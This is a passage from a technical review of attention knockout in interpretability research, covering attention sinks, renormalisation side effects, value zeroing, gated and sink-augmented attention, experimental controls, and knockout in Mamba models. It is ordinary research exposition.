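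If the first token has an ordinary value vector of length 1, blocking the subject also has a larger side effect. The head loses 0.20 of subject content and gains almost as much, 0.175, from the first token.

$A$ can also be large when no single source has much weight. If 576 image positions each receive less than 0.1% of a head's attention but together receive 50%, blocking all of them doubles each remaining weight.

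### What sinks do, and what happens without them

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across sinks while trying to run language models on very long texts. To save memory, they let each new token attend to only the 1,024 most recent tokens. Llama-2-13B then had a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). When they kept the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent ones, perplexity was 5.40. When they replaced the first four with line breaks, it was 5.60, so the content of the original tokens hardly mattered.

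Their explanation is that the softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one, so a head must distribute that weight even when no token is relevant. The first tokens are a convenient place for it because every later position can attend to them.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that attention sinks, such as the start marker, keep a deep model from mixing its tokens together too much. One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start marker, which has the shortest value vector, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Without the start marker, attention in Gemma 7B became more evenly spread, and changing one word in a prompt (such as "greatest" to "best") altered the vectors at other positions much more.

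Sinks also take up more of the attention in bigger models. Barbero and colleagues counted the heads that give the start marker at least 80% of their attention on average, using a measure they credit to Gu and colleagues (2025). These made up 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1, 73% in the 70-billion-parameter version and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter one. When a head gives the sink 80% of its attention at a target, the other sources share the remaining 20%. Blocking any of them can multiply the remaining weights by at most 1.25, while blocking the sink multiplies them by 5.

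This explains two findings that look contradictory. According to *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), the heads that mostly attend to the start marker may be expendable, yet removing the marker itself can badly damage a model. These heads output almost nothing, so removing one changes little, but removing the marker forces them to produce a larger output.

The damage varies widely between models, as Xiao and colleagues found when they compared four of them on 400,000 tokens of text. The total number of tokens that each model could read was the same in every column (4,096 for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others):

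| Model | Perplexity, recent tokens only | First token kept | First four tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |

These cuts affected every head and layer at every position past the limit, so they are far more drastic than blocking one target in nine layers. But they suggest that the size of a first-position effect in one model is a poor predictor of its size in another, and that Llama-2-7B uses more than one of its first tokens as a sink.

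#### Sinks in other places

The sink forms at the first position even without a special start marker there. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved Llama-2-7B's start marker to position 16 and put an ordinary token first. The first position's sink score barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.92, and a sink also formed at the marker's new position. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) notes that models without any start marker also have a sink at the first position.

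*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists other common locations for sinks, including strong delimiters in text and background patches in images. Researchers who block attention to a whole image or a passage with separators may therefore remove a sink without noticing.

Sinks may not be empty. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis of vision-language models arguing that the sink holds structured, global information that affects the output. Under a causal mask, a start marker can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same whatever prompt follows and can't hold anything about a particular image. It could still supply a constant that later layers use. Sinks on image patches can hold information about the whole image, because the image encoder has already mixed information between patches.

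### The first position in factual recall

Because blocking the first position typically lowered the answer's probability whichever token stood there, Geva and colleagues repeated their main experiment with that position left readable:

| Blocked sources | First position also blocked | First position left readable |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, largest drop | 60% | 40% |
| Non-subject tokens, GPT-J, layers 5–20 | about 20% | under 5% |

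(In the middle column, the first position was blocked only if it belonged to the blocked group.)

The two stages remained, but the first position accounted for most of the steady 20% drop in GPT-J's layers 5–20. In a prompt such as "The headquarter of WWE is in", that position holds "The", which can attend only to itself and so contains no information about headquarters. Blocking it therefore can't cause a drop by removing information about the relation, which is consistent with the extraction rate of zero when only the first position was readable.

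Word order therefore determines which measurement the first position inflates. In "Beats Music is owned by", blocking the subject also blocks position 1, while in the WWE prompt, blocking the relation does. This would explain why the relation seemed to matter more, and to matter across all layers, when it came first. It also means the heights of the two curves aren't directly comparable, even within one model. The layers in which the curves peak are more reliable, since they stayed the same after the change.

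The 20 points between 60% and 40% may not all be disturbance, though. If the subject comes first in the prompt, leaving position 1 readable also leaves the subject's first token readable. If that subject is a single token, nothing is left to block, and the prompt pulls the average effect towards zero. The 40% could therefore underestimate the subject's contribution.

Blocking the sink may not always be harmful. In the GPT-2 test that left only the last subject token open, prompts beginning with a longer subject also lost access to position 1, yet the prediction usually stayed the same. That would be unlikely if blocking the first position alone had a large effect. One possible reason is that blocking the sink shifts attention to the subject, whose weight more than triples in the four-source example. If the source that matters stays open, this extra weight may make up for the disturbance.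 When the subject and the sink are blocked together, all the extra weight goes to positions that don't hold the answer.

If a model was trained with a start marker, putting one in front of the prompt separates the two effects, because position 1 then belongs to neither the subject nor the relation.

### Models with a sink built into the softmax

Some newer models give heads another way to switch off. One approach adds a term $c$ to the softmax's denominator:

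$$\alpha_s = \frac{\exp(e_s)}{c + \sum_u \exp(e_u)}$$

The weights on real tokens now sum to less than one, and the rest goes to no token. Xiao and colleagues point out that with $c = 1$, this is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are all zeros. Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Attention Needs to Focus* that OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS learns this extra term during training.

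*Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that, for $c = 1$, the added term lowers the total weight of the real tokens but keeps their ratios. The same holds for any positive $c$, so the derivation above still applies. A block multiplies every remaining weight by $1/(1-A)$, including the weight of the added term, which behaves like a source with a value vector of zero. If the added term holds the 0.70 in the example, blocking the subject raises its weight to 0.875, but the increase adds nothing to the output.

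This is a good situation for knockout. The extra term has no position, so a mask over positions can't block it by accident. Two of the sanity checks given earlier do change:

- The weights on real tokens should no longer sum to one.
- Blocking every source is safe, because the denominator still contains $c$ and the head simply outputs zero.

However, training with $c = 1$ doesn't always stop the first token from being a sink. In *From Attention to Activation* (2024), the first token received 4% of all attention in a GPT-2 model trained with $c = 1$, compared with 46% in an otherwise identical model with the standard softmax. But a 160-million-parameter model that Xiao and colleagues trained with $c = 1$ still depended heavily on its first tokens. Its perplexity was 19.90 when it could attend to the first tokens and recent ones, but 29,214 when it could attend only to recent ones. The standard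 model depended on its first tokens far less, with perplexities of 18.49 and 27.87 respectively.

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a learned term like the one in GPT-OSS. The term absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The final model leaves the term out, partly for that reason. Researchers who block the first position should therefore check how much attention it receives, even in a model with a built-in sink.

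### Models with gated attention

Gated attention puts the off switch after the softmax. A sigmoid function of the target's own vector $x_t$ produces a number between 0 and 1 for each component, and these numbers scale the head's result:

$$\tilde{o}_t = \sigma(x_t W_g) \odot \sum_s \alpha_s v_s$$

Here $W_g$ is a learned matrix and $\odot$ multiplies component by component. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) cites an earlier result in which such a gate reduced the attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and notes that the Qwen3-Next models use this design.

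The weights still sum to one, so a block renormalises them as before, and the gate then scales the whole difference $A(\mu_R - \mu_B)$. In the first blocked layer the gate doesn't change, because it depends only on the vector that enters the layer. A nearly closed gate shrinks both the lost contribution and the side effect of renormalising.

Blocking the first token should do less harm in these models, because it holds less weight. Blocking content tokens may do more. Compare two heads that normally produce the same output. One has the weights from the example, with a first token whose value is exactly zero. The other gives the first token no weight, divides its attention into 0.667 for the subject, 0.20 for the relation and 0.133 for the last position, and has a gate of 0.3 in every component. Multiplying each weight by the gate gives its contribution:

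| Contribution to the output | Both heads, normal | Head with a sink, subject blocked | Gated head, subject blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Relation | 0.06 | 0.075 | 0.18 |
| Last position | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The relation's contribution grows by a quarter in the head with a sink but triples in the gated head, which has no sink to absorb the freed weight. The same knockout could therefore produce different drops in two models that use the subject in the same way. This follows from the arithmetic alone, and measuring how much it matters in trained models would take an experiment.

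Fu and colleagues propose a third design, Elastic-Softmax, which complicates knockout further. It computes ordinary softmax weights, adds a learned offset (initially $-1$ divided by the number of readable tokens) and sets negative results to zero. With four tokens, the offset is $-0.25$, and the example's weights become 0.45 for the first token and zero for the rest. If researchers block the first token and the offset stays the same, the subject's weight rises from zero to 0.417, so the block opens an edge that carried nothing in the normal run.

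### A state the model never met in training

During training, the last position could always attend to all the text before it. A knockout may therefore put the model in an unfamiliar state, which could make the answer worse regardless of what information the blocked edges carried.

Barbero and colleagues have results that support this objection. They trained several models with 120 million parameters and tested them with and without a start marker:

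| Training | Loss with start marker | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marker always first | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| No fixed marker | 2.69 | 2.70 |

The marker carries no information about the text, so the rise to 7.56 can't come from missing information. The model had learned to rely on the marker because it was always there. Blocking a source can therefore cause a large drop in performance even if the source gave the model no information.

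But it doesn't follow that every knockout has this problem. When Mudarisov and colleagues kept only the seven highest-weighted tokens and rescaled their weights, Gemma-7B's loss rose by no more than 5%. At the end of a 1,024-token text, that is a knockout of more than 99% of a target's edges, in every head and layer. Blocking many edges isn't enough to make a model fail, provided that the important sources stay open. (The test is fairly lenient, since a small average rise in loss could hide serious errors on a few tokens.)

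How unusual the resulting state is also depends on whether the sink is blocked. If a head can't attend to the subject but can still attend to the sink, its output is roughly what it produces when no token is relevant, which happened constantly in training. If the sink is blocked, the head may produce a substantial output in cases where it would normally contribute little. The combined output can still be unusual even if each head's output is common, because all the heads in nine consecutive layers would rarely fail to attend to the subject at once in ordinary text.

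Researchers can roughly estimate the side effect by recording $A$ for each head in the normal run. If the blocked sources receive 5% of the attention, the remaining weights grow by about 5%, and it would be hard to attribute a 60% drop to that. If they receive 70%, the remaining weights more than triple, and the drop is much harder to interpret. An average over heads can mislead because a single head with $A = 0.95$ has its remaining weights multiplied by 20.

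Renormalisation can hide an effect as well as exaggerate one. Suppose a prompt names a company twice and a head gives each mention 0.30 of its attention. Blocking one mention raises the other to 0.43, which makes up for nearly half of the blocked attention. Renormalisation may also explain some of the repaired answers in *Back to the Question*, since blocking the distractors raised the weight on the relevant image in every head that attended to both.

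## Variants and controls that separate a lost route from a general disturbance

Attention knockout removes one source position's contribution and enlarges the contributions of all the others, and either effect could change the model's answer. To tell the two effects apart, researchers can remove that contribution without changing the others, or keep the knockout and compare it with controls that cause a similar disturbance but leave the route open.

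### Other ways to cut

As in the previous section, let $A$ be the attention that a head gives to the blocked sources, and let $\mu_B$ and $\mu_R$ be the attention-weighted mean values of the blocked and the remaining sources. The head normally produces $A\mu_B + (1-A)\mu_R$. Each cut changes this differently:

| Cut | Head's output | Other attention weights | New distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | $\mu_R$ | Grow | The remaining sources contribute more than usual |
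| Value zeroing | $(1-A)\mu_R$ | Stay the same | The output may be unusually small |
| Mean value $m$ | $Am + (1-A)\mu_R$ | Stay the same | The mean may resemble no real value vector |
| Donor value $v'$ from another input | $Av' + (1-A)\mu_R$ | Stay the same | The other input's content comes in |
| Freed weight sent to the first token | $Av_1 + (1-A)\mu_R$ | Only the first token's grows | The first token adds content if its value isn't small |
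| Knockout that leaves sinks readable | $\mu_R$, including the sinks | Grow, but usually less | Information in the sinks still gets through |
| Scores lowered | $\dfrac{\lambda A\mu_B + (1-A)\mu_R}{1-(1-\lambda)A}$ | Grow, but less | The source still gets through, more weakly |

Replacing a value vector with its mean over several prompts removes what is specific to the current prompt but keeps what the averaged vectors share. If every prompt in the average has a company name at that position, the mean can still encode that a company name is there. Averaging vectors that point in different directions also produces a shorter vector. For example, the mean of four mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length 0.5.

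A donor value comes from a run on another input, so it is a vector the model really produces. But, as in activation patching, it can supply information that points to another answer, so a drop in performance doesn't show that the original value was useful.

Moving the freed weight to the first token imitates a head with no relevant token to attend to. In the earlier example with four sources, cutting off the subject this way raises the first token's contribution from 0.07 to 0.09 and leaves the contributions of the relation and the last position unchanged. This works only if the first token is the sink. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, looked for the text token that receives the most attention in each of ten vision-language models. It was the first token in models built on Qwen3 and Mistral, a line break in the system prompt in one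 built on Qwen2.5, and a marker just after the start marker in three Gemma-4 models.

Leaving the attention sinks unblocked, as Geva and colleagues did with the first position, is simpler because the softmax then automatically shifts much of the attention weight freed by the knockout to them.

Subtracting a constant from a source's score multiplies its exponential by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. This has little effect on a dominant source, since halving the exponential of a source with a weight of 0.80 lowers its weight only to 0.67. Halving the value vector instead halves the source's contribution exactly and leaves all the weights unchanged. With either method, a null result is weak evidence that the model doesn't need the route, because a weaker signal may be enough.

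### Value zeroing

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, proposed value zeroing to measure how much each token's vector depends on every other token within one layer. The score for source $s$ and target $t$ takes four steps:

1. Run the layer normally and record its output vector $x_t$ at the target.
2. Set the source's value vector to zero in every head. Leave all queries and keys alone, so the attention weights stay the same.
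3. Compute the rest of the layer, including the residual addition, layer normalisation and the MLP. This gives an alternative vector $x_t^{\neg s}$.
4. Compare the two vectors by cosine distance:

$$C_{t,s} = 1 - \cos\big(x_t^{\neg s},\, x_t\big)$$

A score of zero means the vector's direction did not change. Mohebbi and colleagues repeat this for every source and rescale the scores so they sum to one for each target.

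The score describes one layer and is computed without comparing the model's answers, so it can't show whether the answer depends on the source token. To test that, researchers can keep the source's value vector at zero and run the remaining layers. Zeroing the vector cuts the source off from every target. To cut only one edge, they can instead set that edge's attention weight to zero after the softmax, without rescaling the other weights.

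#### The test on cue words

Mohebbi and colleagues tested the score on sentences in which a single cue word determines the correct answer. In "Sara noticed ___ white hospitals", for example, only "hospitals" determines whether the missing word is "these" or "this". They collected 4,276 such sentences from BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that differ in grammaticality, and used half of them for evaluation. BERT, a 12-layer encoder model, chose correctly 96% of the time, or 99% after fine-tuning, so it had to be using the cue word somewhere.

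Raw attention weights highlighted the cue word less than random scores did. In every layer, value zeroing gave the cue word more weight than the other methods for measuring how tokens mix did.

Two further tests used rank correlations. The first asked whether the layers in which a score highlights the cue are also those in which a classifier can best read singular or plural from the target's vector. The second combined the scores across layers and compared them with the damage from replacing each word by an unknown-word token. Each cell gives the pretrained model first and the fine-tuned one second:

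| Score | Agreement with the classifier | Agreement with replacing words |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weight | 0.10, 0.08 | −0.10, −0.07 |
| Length of the weighted value vector | 0.52, 0.56 | 0.19, 0.14 |
| Value zeroing | 0.65, 0.64 | 0.26, 0.31 |

Value zeroing did best in all four comparisons, but the correlations in the last column are weak. One reason may be that replacing a word also changes queries and keys, which value zeroing is designed to leave unchanged. The first column is based on only about a dozen layers per model, and all three models (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) are text encoders.

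### How far the two methods agree

Geva and colleagues describe knockout as "zeroing-out all the attention edges", which could also describe value zeroing, but their formula changes the scores before the softmax. Both methods have the same blocking effect in that the source's value vector adds nothing to the target.

In a single head, their outputs even point in the same direction, since $\mu_R$ is just $(1-A)\mu_R$ divided by $1-A$. Only the length differs.

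Value zeroing and knockout can give outputs that point in different directions once the heads are summed, because $A$ varies between heads. Suppose the attention-weighted mean value of the remaining sources has length 1 in each of two heads, and the two means are perpendicular. The first head gives the blocked source no attention and the second gives it 90%. Value zeroing leaves contributions of length 1 and 0.1, while knockout leaves both at length 1, so the summed outputs under the two methods point almost 40 degrees apart.

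Knockout also removes all influence of the source's key on the target in that layer. Under value zeroing, the key still helps determine $A$, so the output $(1-A)\mu_R$ shrinks when the source matches the query well. A later layer could in principle detect a match from this change. This could matter for label words, whose keys carry the class of the example, as Gao and Gao found. Replacing the source's value with a mean or donor value also leaves $A$ dependent on the key, so these replacements can't show that nothing from the source reached the target in that layer.

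### Three cuts on one token

In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared knockout, value zeroing and donor values in the robot-control model π0.5. They tested one version of the model on five simulated kitchen tasks, such as closing a fridge and opening a drawer. The model refines random noise into a sequence of 50 actions in ten steps, carries out the first five actions and then plans again.

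The start marker is the model's most sink-like token. In 12 of 18 layers it receives more attention from the action tokens than all the image tokens or all the language tokens do. In layer 1 it gets 78% of the attention, and its value vector has a length of 0.73, compared with a median of 12.50 for image tokens. Zheng and colleagues cut it off from the action tokens in three ways:

| Cut on the start marker | Median change in the actions | Successes out of 250 | Change in points (95% interval) |
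|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 107 | |
| Knockout | 0.036 | 116 | +3.6 (−1.5 to +8.7) |
| Value zeroing | 0.238 | 140 | +13.2 (+7.0 to +19.4) |
| Donor value | 0.003 | 107 | 0.0 (−4.6 to +4.6) |

The second column gives the root-mean-square difference from a normal run with the same noise, over 15 initial states. For comparison, two normal runs with different noise differed by about 0.33 in a separate sample.

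The knockout, value-zeroing and donor results are consistent if the start marker supplies nearly the same vector whatever the robot sees, since a donor value preserves that vector and zeroing removes it. Knockout alone would suggest that the marker hardly matters, while zeroing alone would suggest that it strongly affects the actions and that the robot does better without it. Image and text positions in π0.5 can attend to each other, so the marker could have gathered information about the scene. The algebra can't rule this out, but the donor experiment does, because replacing the marker's value with one from another scene made almost no difference.

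#### Local size and final effect

The previous section's formula predicts that knockout should change the head's output more than value zeroing here, because a sink itself contributes little to that output. Zheng and colleagues measured average changes of 5.67 for knockout and 2.96 for value zeroing right after the attention sublayer. Yet knockout moved the final actions less than a sixth as far as value zeroing did.

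They do not explain why the order reverses. Their local measurement also excludes about half of the cases in layer 1, where the marker receives the most attention. Still, the comparison gives researchers a reason not to choose a cut by how little it changes the layer where they apply it. Later layers may correct a large change in one direction and amplify a small change in another.

A large change in the actions can also accompany better performance. In a second run, zeroing the marker's value raised success by 6.0 points (95% interval 0.2 to 11.8), and halving it raised success by 5.6 points. Among attempts that succeeded with and without the marker's value, the robot finished in 393 steps without it and 443 with it. Because each attempt has a time limit, speed may explain part of the gain, but Zheng and colleagues did not establish the mechanism. They report the gain only for this version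 of the model.

Knockout and value zeroing agreed much better on the first and last action tokens, where they raised success by 3.2 and 2.8 points respectively. These two tokens hold only 5.4% of the attention among action tokens, so blocking them leaves little weight to redistribute. Running both cuts is therefore an easy check. If they agree, renormalisation probably isn't responsible for the result, and if they disagree, the first thing to examine is the amount of attention on the blocked sources.

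### Moving attention to the image or back to the sink

Zhang, Martin and colleagues compared two destinations for freed attention. In seven of their ten vision-language models, a few image tokens act as sinks and receive between a quarter and four fifths of the attention on the image at the layer where the effect is strongest. The keys of these tokens point in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key.

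Their key edit uses this finding. In each layer, it flags image tokens whose keys align closely with the text sink's key. With $\hat u$ for the direction of that key, it moves each flagged key to the median of the image keys along this one direction:

$$k_s \leftarrow k_s - \big(k_s \cdot \hat u - \operatorname{median}_{j}(k_j \cdot \hat u)\big)\,\hat u$$

The token no longer attracts unusually high attention, but other tokens can still attend to it, and its value vector stays the same. The alternative, taken from Kang and colleagues (2025), redistributes the sinks' attention among the other image tokens in proportion to the attention they already receive.

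| | Key edit | Redistribution over the image |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four with image sinks and no sliding window | Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B |
| Where the attention goes | Mostly to the text sink | To the other image tokens |
| Accuracy | Changes by at most 3 points | Stays flat |
| Same answer as the normal model | 94–99% | 89–97% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.001–0.004 | 0.01–0.09 |

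The text sink's share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 points after the key edit, and Zhang, Martin and colleagues conclude that the image sinks had "borrowed" this attention. Where the attention went is weak evidence on its own, because the softmax sends freed attention to whichever positions already hold the most, and the text sink already held 40–57%. Their stronger evidence is an experiment in which they gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, and those tokens took 91–97% of the attention on the image.

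Redistribution raised attention to the object in question by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B without improving accuracy. This is weak evidence against the idea that blocking distractors in *Back to the Question* helped by increasing attention to the relevant image. The two cases differ, though, because distractor images contain misleading content and sinks mostly don't.

Editing keys can be harmful. Most layers in Gemma-4 attend only within a limited window, and the text sink often lies outside it. The image sinks there have value vectors of ordinary size and supply most of the attention output, and editing their keys produced a divergence of up to 0.53. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the edit lowered accuracy by 7 points because it created a new sink in layer 2 with nearly 1,000 times the average attention.

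### A set of controls

None of the cuts avoids every distortion, so a convincing study also needs comparisons. Published studies have used most of the following:

1. Apply the same cut to other edges in the same layers. Khan and colleagues did this in Laya with six other kinds of edge. Zheng and colleagues used other positions. Donor values at the first and last action tokens lowered success by 3.2 to 7.2 points, depending on the donor, while donor values at two tokens near the start of the sequence lowered it by 28.4. But the robot carries out both of those actions and never the last one, so the difference may not be about position. Cutting two tokens in the middle, which the robot also doesn't carry out, would separate the explanations.

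2. Compare with random sources that match the blocked ones in number and in attention weight. *Label Words are Anchors* used random words, and *How VLMs Plan What's Next* used random heads. Matching the attention weight matters because ten random tokens may hold 1% of a head's attention where ten chosen ones hold 40%, and cutting them would barely disturb the head.

3. Check a task that should survive. *Instruction Anchor* used general knowledge questions, and Khan and colleagues used questions with the original option names. The model should be about equally sure of its answers on both tasks, since the starting probability affects how large a drop looks.

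4. Choose the window on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another. With 20 independent windows and no real effect, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 64%. (Overlapping windows lower this figure.) Khan and colleagues chose their layers on two types of question and tested them on two others.

5. Repeat the normal run. Because of small numerical differences on the GPU, Zheng and colleagues found that two identical runs disagreed on whether the robot succeeded in 7–11% of attempts. They therefore compared each cut only with the normal attempts from the same run.

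Matching attention weight is often impossible when the blocked sources hold a large share. One option is to lower a sink's score just enough to free the same weight. If the blocked sources have total weight $A$ and the sink has weight $w$, this means multiplying the sink's exponential by $\lambda = 1 - A/w$. In the four-source example, blocking the subject frees 0.20, so the factor is 0.71. This raises the weights of the relation and the last position to 0.075 and 0.05, as the real block does, but the subject stays readable and its weight rises to 0.25. If the answer survives this control but not the knockout, the larger contributions of those two positions are unlikely to be the cause. The control follows from the arithmetic and still needs testing on trained models.

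Zheng and colleagues rearranged attention without blocking any tokens. They replaced the attention among action tokens with a fixed pattern that depends only on the distance between two tokens. Success on three tasks was 42.7%, compared with 38.7% normally. When they assigned exactly the same weights to different tokens, success fell to 4.0%, so the loss came from which tokens received the weights and not from the sizes of the weights.

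The same experiment shows why held-out prompts matter. The pattern used on each of these three tasks came from the other two. A pattern estimated from all three lowered successes on two further tasks, from 23 to 14 out of 50 on one and from 34 to 21 out of 50 on the other.

Controls can also expose a faulty intervention. Zhang, Martin and colleagues first removed the sink direction from keys instead of moving them to the median. In Pixtral-12B, this only halved the sink's share of attention. When they did the same to random image tokens, those tokens' share rose from zero to 56%. The ordinary image keys in this model point away from the text sink, so a key with no component in that direction attracts more attention than they do. Moving keys to the median solved the problem.

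An untrained model provides another baseline. Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, applied value zeroing to 1,000 French recordings with words such as "livre" and "livres", which sound the same. The models had to use a cue word, such as "les", to choose the spelling. Each word covers about 19 audio frames, so the researchers zeroed all of a word's frames together. In XLSR-53, an encoder-only model, the cue word's score rose in the middle layers, while an untrained copy had low, even scores throughout. In the encoder of Whisper-medium, the trained scores were slightly higher than the untrained ones only in a few late layers.

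They confirmed this difference by silencing the cue in the recording, which had little effect on Whisper's confidence. Removing the cue from the text Whisper had already written lowered confidence sharply, so the model was taking the cue from its own transcript. As a control, they also silenced the ambiguous word itself, which should lower confidence in any model. Such a control is useful whenever a block has no effect, because it tests whether the measurement could have detected an effect.

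## Models without softmax attention: knockout in Mamba

Mamba, introduced in 2023, is a family of state-space language models with no attention scores for researchers to set to minus infinity. Each layer keeps a running state of fixed size and updates it with every token, so the last position receives information from "Music" only through that state. Researchers can still block one position's influence on another, because the arithmetic of the update lets them separate each token's contribution. Removing one contribution leaves the others in that layer unchanged, so Mamba provides a partial check on whether renormalisation explains the results in transformers.

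### Unrolling the state

A Mamba layer handles each component of its input vector, called a channel, separately. For one channel with input $u_t$, state $h_t$ and output $y_t$, the update is:

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t u_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

$\bar{A}_t$ determines how much of the old state survives, $\bar{B}_t$ how strongly the new token enters it, and $C_t$ what the layer reads out. All three depend on the current token. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, substituted the first equation into itself repeatedly, starting from an empty state, and got a sum over positions:

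$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} \tilde{\alpha}_{t,s}\, u_s, \qquad \tilde{\alpha}_{t,s} = C_t \Big(\prod_{k=s+1}^{t} \bar{A}_k\Big) \bar{B}_s$$

The $\tilde{\alpha}_{t,s}$ form an implicit attention matrix, with a row for each target and a column for each source. $C_t$ acts like a query and $\bar{B}_s$ like a key, and the product between them gives the share of the source's contribution that remains after the intervening positions. Setting one entry to zero removes exactly $\tilde{\alpha}_{t,s}u_s$ from the output at $t$, much as a knockout removes one edge. Each channel has its own matrix, so researchers have to zero the entry in all of them.

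Suppose a channel's state is a single number, $\bar{B}$ and $C$ are always 1, and each step keeps half of the previous state. At "by", the entries for "Beats Music is owned by" are 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Blocking the subject, "Beats Music", sets the first two to zero. The other three don't change, because no softmax forces the entries to sum to one. The closest equivalent in a transformer is setting an attention weight to zero after the softmax without rescaling the rest.

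However, a token can also erase part of what earlier tokens wrote to the state. If only a tenth of the state survives "is", the entries for "Beats" and "Music" shrink to 0.0125 and 0.025. Zeroing the entry for "is" removes what that token wrote but leaves the erasure in place. *Sightline* proves that writing and erasing are separate flows in a Mamba-2 layer, and that the size of the erasing flow doesn't depend on how much the target reads the token. In softmax attention, a token can also weaken the others by taking weight from them, but only to the extent that the target attends to it.

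### A convolution that leaks

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tried to cut single edges in the 64-layer Mamba-2.8b by subtracting the blocked source's term from the target's output. The model could often still refer to the blocked token in copying and factual recall tasks.

Some of a token's information still gets through after its entry is removed, because a short convolution before Mamba's state update mixes each position with the three before it. In "Beats Music is owned by", the mixed vectors at "is", "owned" and "by" all contain some of "Music". Removing the entry for "Music" leaves the entries for these three positions, including the last position, "by", itself. Subtracting the remaining information about "Music" is hard because the model applies a nonlinear function after the convolution, so the contributions of the four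 tokens are no longer additive.

*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2025) extends the implicit matrix to cover most parts of the block, and to other recurrent models such as RWKV. Applying knockout to this larger matrix might block more of the leak, but that would need testing.

Sen Sharma and colleagues instead stopped a token from reaching any later position. They replaced its vector just before the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. They did this for 700 facts from six relations, in windows of 10 layers:

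- Blocking the non-subject tokens in early-middle layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 50%.
- Blocking the subject caused two drops, one in early layers and one in layers 43–48. They attribute the early drop to the model combining the parts of the name.
- Blocking only the last subject token caused a drop around layers 20–21, by which point the model apparently needs to have recognised the whole name.

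This resembles the transformer results, but the block is much less precise than a knockout. It changes every position after the source, so it can't show whether the last position reads the subject directly in layers 43–48 or through tokens in between. For this reason, Sen Sharma and colleagues say they can't make strong claims about the last position.

### The same facts in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2

*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* returned to blocking single edges, by setting the chosen entries of the implicit matrix to zero in both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. Mamba-2 is a later version whose update is closer to ordinary attention. Its standard code never builds the matrix, so the study first had to rewrite the layer.

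For Mamba-1, zeroing an entry is algebraically the same as the subtraction that Sen Sharma and colleagues tried, so information still leaks through the convolution. The study lists the convolution among the "token-independent operations" that its method can't examine, although the convolution mixes neighbouring tokens. It defends zeroing entries on the grounds that doing so reproduces patterns known from transformers. As with other kinds of leakage, the leak through the convolution is mainly a problem for the null results.

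The main comparison used 672 CounterFact prompts that all the models completed correctly. The models were Mamba-1 (130 million to 2.8 billion parameters), Mamba-2 (130 million to 2.7 billion), the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba and GPT-2 (355 million to 1.5 billion). The researchers blocked the last position's access to four sources in windows of nine layers. They report the results mostly as curves, which show these patterns:

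| Blocked source | GPT-2 | Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Drop in late-intermediate layers | Drop in late-intermediate layers | Drop in late-intermediate layers |
| Relation | Large drop in very early layers, then fading | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | Drop in later layers, then a rise |
| First token | Clear drop | Little effect | Little effect |
| Last position itself | Little effect | Sharp rise in the last layers | Little effect |

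The patterns were similar when each model was tested on its own set of correctly answered prompts. Three Llama 3 models and two Mistral models also behaved much like GPT-2, so the differences from Mamba aren't specific to that older model.

The subject result is the best supported because it appeared in every model. In the Mamba models, the sensitive layers were at roughly 70% of the depth. In Mamba-2.8b, that is close to layers 43–48, where Sen Sharma and colleagues found their late drop by blocking information flow in a different way.

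#### Conflicting results for the relation

Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the relation had a large effect in early-middle layers of Mamba-2.8b, whereas the single-edge study found that Mamba depends on it only in later layers.

Both results could be right, because the blocks cut different routes. In the early layers, relation tokens may pass information to each other, and only a block on all later positions would stop this. The convolution could also matter, because relation words often fall within the three tokens it carries forward to the last position, so a single-edge block could easily fail to stop their information. The studies also used different datasets, so applying both blocks to the same prompts would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

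#### A block that makes the answer nearly certain

When the researchers blocked information flow from the last position to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been. Blocking this flow in only the last layer was enough to produce the rise. The researchers call this surprising and do not explain it.

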